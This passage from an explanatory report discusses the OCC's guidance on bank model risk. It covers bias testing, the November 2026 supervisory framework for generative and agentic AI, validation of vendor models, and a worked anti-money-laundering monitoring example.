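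A bank that tested each input separately would miss this. Examiners were to consider whether validation assessed bias in the model's outcomes as well as in its data. Comparing rejection rates by group would reveal the difference here, but not whether it was justified. To judge that, the bank would need to know whether the rejected applicants were in fact more likely to default, and whether another model could predict default just as accurately with less effect on the minority.

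Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The OCC referred to both in the booklet, but in July 2025 it told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. The invented model has no data on anyone's group, so it would mainly raise a question of disparate impact. An examiner could still ask whether the model predicted default accurately, or whether the bank had chosen the inputs to exclude the minority, but could no longer pursue the unequal effect alone. This removed much of the practical force of the OCC's warning about interacting inputs.

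### Generative and agentic AI after April 2026

The OCC left generative and agentic AI out of the April 2026 guidance because it considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI can carry out tasks by taking actions itself. The agencies planned to issue their promised request for information "in the near future".

Under the booklet, a bank was to match its controls to a system's function, whatever the bank called the system. Later, whether the guidance applied depended on the type of technology. A machine-learning model that estimates default risk could still be covered, but a chatbot that generates its answers could not, even if customers relied on those answers for important decisions.

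On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a supervisory framework for its examiners and announced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence", a name that follows an executive order, for the technologies previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework is therefore not limited to machines more capable than people. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

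The OCC grouped the framework's 16 components under six pillars. Purpose covers what a system may do, and risk covers the consequences if its output or action is unfit. Control covers ways to prevent unsafe actions, while oversight covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it. Resilience is the ability to contain failures and recover from them, and assurance is evidence that the controls keep working. The OCC also included an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers.

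The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can add to operational, compliance or credit risk, and banks are to manage it as part of those risks. This approach, like the booklet's, means examiners do not have to judge AI apart from the work it does.

The table shows other ways the framework differs from the booklet. It draws partly on a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

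| Subject | 2021 booklet | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI, whether or not it was a model | Mainly generative and agentic AI; the April 2026 guidance applies to other AI models |
| Basis for controls | The system's materiality and complexity, and the risk of the activity | Consequences, how much agency the bank hands over, and human oversight, rather than technical sophistication |
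| Inventory | A list of AI uses | An inventory that may link each use to its owner, autonomy and monitoring |
| Explainability | A factor in risk ratings; thorough understanding for underwriting | One of several factors in classifying a use |
| Systems that change | Policies on validating updated parameters | Checks that a bank may adapt to the rate of change and to varying outputs |
| Human involvement | Clear limits on use, but nothing on human approval of AI actions | Approval before an action, or monitoring by someone able to intervene |

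The biggest advance over the booklet is in the treatment of systems that can take actions. The OCC gave the example that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. If the bank's chatbot could also refund card charges, an examiner could ask which refunds it may make, whether the bank can reverse them, and at what amount a person must approve them. An examiner using the booklet could have asked the same questions but would have had to think of them without guidance.

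The framework also covers systems that may answer the same question differently each time. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000, a test of 100 questions has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Monitoring the system in use is therefore essential, even if it did well in tests before launch.

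The framework seems less demanding than the booklet on explainability, at least for underwriting. It treats explainability as one factor among others, such as customer impact, autonomy and whether the bank can reverse a decision. This makes sense for large language models, because a bank may be unable to fully explain how one produced a sentence but can still check the sentence and restrict what the system does. The approach is less reassuring for a system that rejects loan applicants, who need a reason they can understand.

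### Whether the existing tools are enough

The framework partly addresses critics' complaint in the spring of 2026 that regulators had left generative AI without guidance. It is for OCC examiners only and sets no standards for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster points out that it still shows banks what examiners may consider. Banks are likely to prepare for those questions, as they could with the booklet.

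The OCC's position is closer to the view that the existing tools are enough. It presents the framework as a supplement to established work on models, technology, compliance and operational risk. It also writes mostly about what banks "may" do, whereas in the booklet it often wrote "should". This wording suits the trade groups that had objected to examiners reading guidance too prescriptively, and it leaves room for methods that are still changing quickly. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

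The existing tools work well for a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, because the bank can eventually compare the predictions with what borrowers did. They work less well for a chatbot or an agent, which may produce no estimate to compare with an outcome. The bank must first decide what counts as a good answer or a proper action, then find a reliable way to check thousands of them. Examiners can already criticize a bank that takes material risks by doing this badly, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a bank has done it well.

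## How examiners were to judge models bought from third parties

Lenders often buy a credit score instead of building one. A credit bureau can fit its score to loans pooled from many lenders, which gives it far more cases than a small bank has. The OCC accepted such purchases in the booklet but wrote that using a third party does not diminish the responsibility of a bank's board and senior managers to run the bank safely and lawfully. If a bought score is wrong, the bank bears the losses and must answer to the examiner.

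A third-party model is one that a bank buys or has an outside firm build. The OCC wanted banks to apply two sets of controls to such models. Third-party risk management covers the supplier, including whether it is likely to stay in business and can keep customers' data safe. Model risk management covers the model itself. A bank needs both because a sound company can sell a poor model, and a supplier's failure causes problems even when its model is good.

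### From purchase to contingency plan

Examiners discussed with managers whether they understood how a model worked before buying it. The OCC listed five kinds of information that a bank typically obtains from the supplier: evidence explaining the model's design and intended use, information about the data behind it, test results, its limitations, and setup instructions. The data matter because a score built on data from salaried borrowers may not suit a bank that lends to seasonal farm workers.

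The bank was then to validate the model by the same principles it applied to models built in-house, though the process could differ somewhat. Vendors often design a product for many kinds of customers and leave each bank to adjust it. The examiner checked whether the bank had documented and justified its adjustments, and whether its staff understood them.

Examiners also considered whether the contract protected the bank's needs and rights, including customers' privacy, and gave regulators access to information. Without a right of access, a vendor might refuse to show an examiner material it considered a trade secret. According to the OCC, managers who understand how a model works can negotiate a better contract.

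Once the model was in use, the OCC expected the vendor to monitor it and share the results, and expected the bank to monitor it too, using the bank's own outcomes. Suppose a vendor's score predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and one bank supplies 1% of the loans the vendor tracks. If that bank's borrowers default at 4% and everyone else's at 2%, the vendor's overall figure is 2.02%, so the vendor would see nothing wrong even though the bank had twice the defaults it expected.

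The bank needed a contingency plan in case either side ended the contract, the vendor closed, or the vendor stopped offering or supporting the model. The OCC said the plan might include keeping as much knowledge as possible in-house.

### Testing a model without its code

Vendors often treat their code as proprietary, so a validator may not be able to read a model's formula. The agencies wrote in 2011 that banks may therefore have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. For a bought credit score, a validator could double an applicant's debts and see whether the score falls, or compare the score with another bureau's for the same applicants.

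With these tests, a validator finds only the faults that the chosen cases trigger. Two bureaus may also have built their scores on much the same loans, so the scores could agree even if they share an error. The agencies had warned that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort.

Many vendors supply a report from a firm that has certified or validated the model. The OCC told banks not to accept these reports uncritically. Managers were to understand what had limited the validator's work, including any difficulty in assessing the model's processes and code. A validator who saw only the vendor's documents may have confirmed little beyond the documents' consistency. Even a thorough report covers the model in general, so it cannot show that the model suits a particular bank's customers or that the bank has set it up correctly.

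A bank could also hire its own outside validator. It then typically assigned an employee to check that the validator had completed the agreed work, judge whether the work met the bank's standards, and follow up on any problems.

### Differences within the booklet, and what they meant for a small bank

The commentary, the procedures and the questionnaire differed in what they covered on third-party models.

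| Subject | Commentary (pp. 48–51) | Procedures (pp. 73–75) | Questionnaire (pp. 99–101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Sufficiently detailed | Sufficiently detailed and from the bank's own data | Detailed and from the bank's own data |
| Use and effect of alternative data, such as cash-flow records | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Regulators' access to information | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
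| Use of the latest release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |

The first difference mattered most to small banks. A vendor can send every customer the same general test results, but results from a bank's own data require separate work for each bank. The procedure applied "if" the bank obtained information from the vendor, so an examiner reading it literally could have skipped it at a bank that had obtained none. The questionnaire did not have this gap because it asked whether the bank obtained the results.

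Even with the vendor's help, a small bank may have too few loans for a useful test. Suppose a score predicts eight defaults among a bank's 400 car loans, and 12 occur. That is 50% more than predicted, but even if the score were perfectly accurate, 12 or more defaults would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The bank might need several years of loans to determine whether the score is inaccurate.

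The question about the latest release could also mislead an examiner. The OCC wanted validation before use, so a bank that had not yet validated a new release had good reason to stay with the old one, but it would still have had to answer "no".

The OCC let model developers or users at small banks do part of the validation if an independent person with the right technical knowledge critically reviewed their work. But a bank that buys a model because it has no modelers may not employ such a person. If it hires an outside validator, it pays for both the model and the validation, and still needs an employee who can evaluate the validator's work.

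### An invented money-laundering monitor

A bank buys software that screens transactions for signs of money laundering. In one quarter, it raises alerts on 2,000 transactions and passes another 100,000. Analysts escalate 300 of the alerts for closer review, and 60 of those lead to suspicious activity reports, which banks file with the US Treasury.

The bank cannot back-test this model, so it uses the alternative that the OCC described. In the first part, "above the line" testing, the bank reviews the transactions that raised alerts.

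| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 300 ÷ 2,000 | 15% |
| Alerts that led to a report | 60 ÷ 2,000 | 3% |
| Alerts that proved false | 1,940 ÷ 2,000 | 97% |

The last figure looks alarming because harmless transactions are so common. The software raised alerts on only about 2% of them, but even that small share far outnumbers the suspicious ones.

In the second part, testing "below the line", the bank looks for suspicious transactions that the software missed. It draws a random sample of 500 from the 100,000 transactions that raised no alert, and its analysts find two that the bank should have reported. That is 0.4%, which suggests about 400 misses among the 100,000. If so, the software caught only 60 of about 460 suspicious transactions, or 13%.

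With only two cases, though, the estimate is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 misses to about 1,400, so the software may have caught more than half of the suspicious transactions or as few as 4%. If the bank sampled 5,000 transactions and found 20 suspicious ones, the estimate would still be 400, but the interval would narrow to about 240 to 620, and the analysts would have ten times as much work.

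The OCC wanted the rate of false negatives to be within the bank's risk tolerance. It did not specify whether this meant the share of unflagged transactions that were suspicious (0.4% here) or the share of suspicious transactions that the software missed (87%). A bank with a tolerance of 1% could pass on the first measure and fail on the second. An examiner would therefore need to ask how the bank had defined the rate and how large its sample was.

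The bank can do this without the vendor's code, because it has its own records of the transactions and the analysts' decisions. It can test its adjustments in the same way. Suppose it wants to raise the threshold for alerts on cash deposits to save analysts' time. It reruns the quarter's transactions at the higher threshold and finds that the change would remove 800 alerts, including six that led to reports. The bank would have to justify losing a tenth of its reports in order to cut alerts by 40%.

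### General-purpose AI reached over the internet

Suppose the bank now sends each alert over the internet to a general-purpose language model, which recommends whether to escalate it. The developer discloses little about the training data and changes the model often. The booklet's principle of matching controls to a system's function would still have applied.

The bank would struggle at the first step because it could obtain only some of the five kinds of information. The booklet cites a bulletin of questions and answers in which the OCC (2020) recognized that banks may not receive all the information they seek about suppliers that support critical activities. In that case, the OCC expected a bank to find other ways to analyze the supplier, set up controls that reduce the risk, and prepare for interruptions in service.

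The bank could also test the language model on 300 alerts that its analysts have already decided and compare the answers. It could change a detail that should not matter, such as a customer's name, and see whether the recommendation changes. The instructions the bank writes for the model are a form of customization, so the bank would need to document them and test any changes.

The developer's own changes are harder to control. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, warns that a third-party model can behave differently under the same name and disappears on a published schedule. He recommends paired statistical tests before each upgrade, with the old and new versions answering the same cases, because an average score can hide changes in individual answers. If each version disagrees with the analysts on 15 of the 300 alerts, both score 95%, but the new version's 15 errors may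 all be on alerts that the old one handled correctly.

The bank needs access to both versions at the same time to run a paired test, so the contract becomes more important. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, adopted a contract clause on AI in September 2026. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends the same structure to private buyers but cautions them not to assume they have the government's bargaining power.

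Small banks have trouble getting information even from suppliers that specialize in banking. The OCC (2025) asked community banks about their difficulties with contract terms, due diligence and access to data. In September 2026, regulators said that core service providers, which run banks' basic account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). This evidence is not about AI developers, but a community bank seems unlikely to get more information from a developer with a great many other customers.

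The American Bankers Association wanted the OCC to help develop common due diligence standards and regulators to examine more suppliers directly, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) records that banks also want to know how far they must supervise their suppliers' own suppliers. This matters for AI because a product that a bank buys from one firm may run on another firm's language model.

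### Later guidance on vendors

The booklet referred examiners to a bulletin on third-party relationships, in which the OCC (2013) expressed concern that banks' risk management was not keeping pace with the risks. The 2020 questions and answers supplemented that bulletin. According to the compliance company 360factors, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the bulletin with joint guidance in June 2023. The booklet, still in its first version, continued to cite the old bulletin.

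The agencies now plan to replace the 2023 guidance as well. Under their September 2026 proposal, a bank may decide that other factors make up for information a supplier cannot share, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks could also join a consortium to manage third-party risk together, which might help small banks that use the same product but cannot each test it. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated banking activities. The proposal omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers. The agencies extended the comment period to 16 December 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

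The April 2026 model guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has only two paragraphs on vendor products. It acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but says the principles still apply. It still describes validation, monitoring and documented customization as sound practice. The vendor section no longer contains the 2011 advice to require developmental evidence from the vendor, keep knowledge in-house and have a contingency plan. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the expectations for validating vendor models "streamlined".

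That guidance does not cover the language model in the example, because it excludes generative AI. The OCC's November 2026 framework does cover it, and third-party and vendor risk is one of the framework's 16 components. The OCC placed this component under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit, so examiners are to look at vendors partly for evidence that controls keep working. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to its reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. It may also revisit its privacy controls when the model or the provider changes. The bank can keep up with monthly updates only if the developer tells it what has changed or lets it test the new version.
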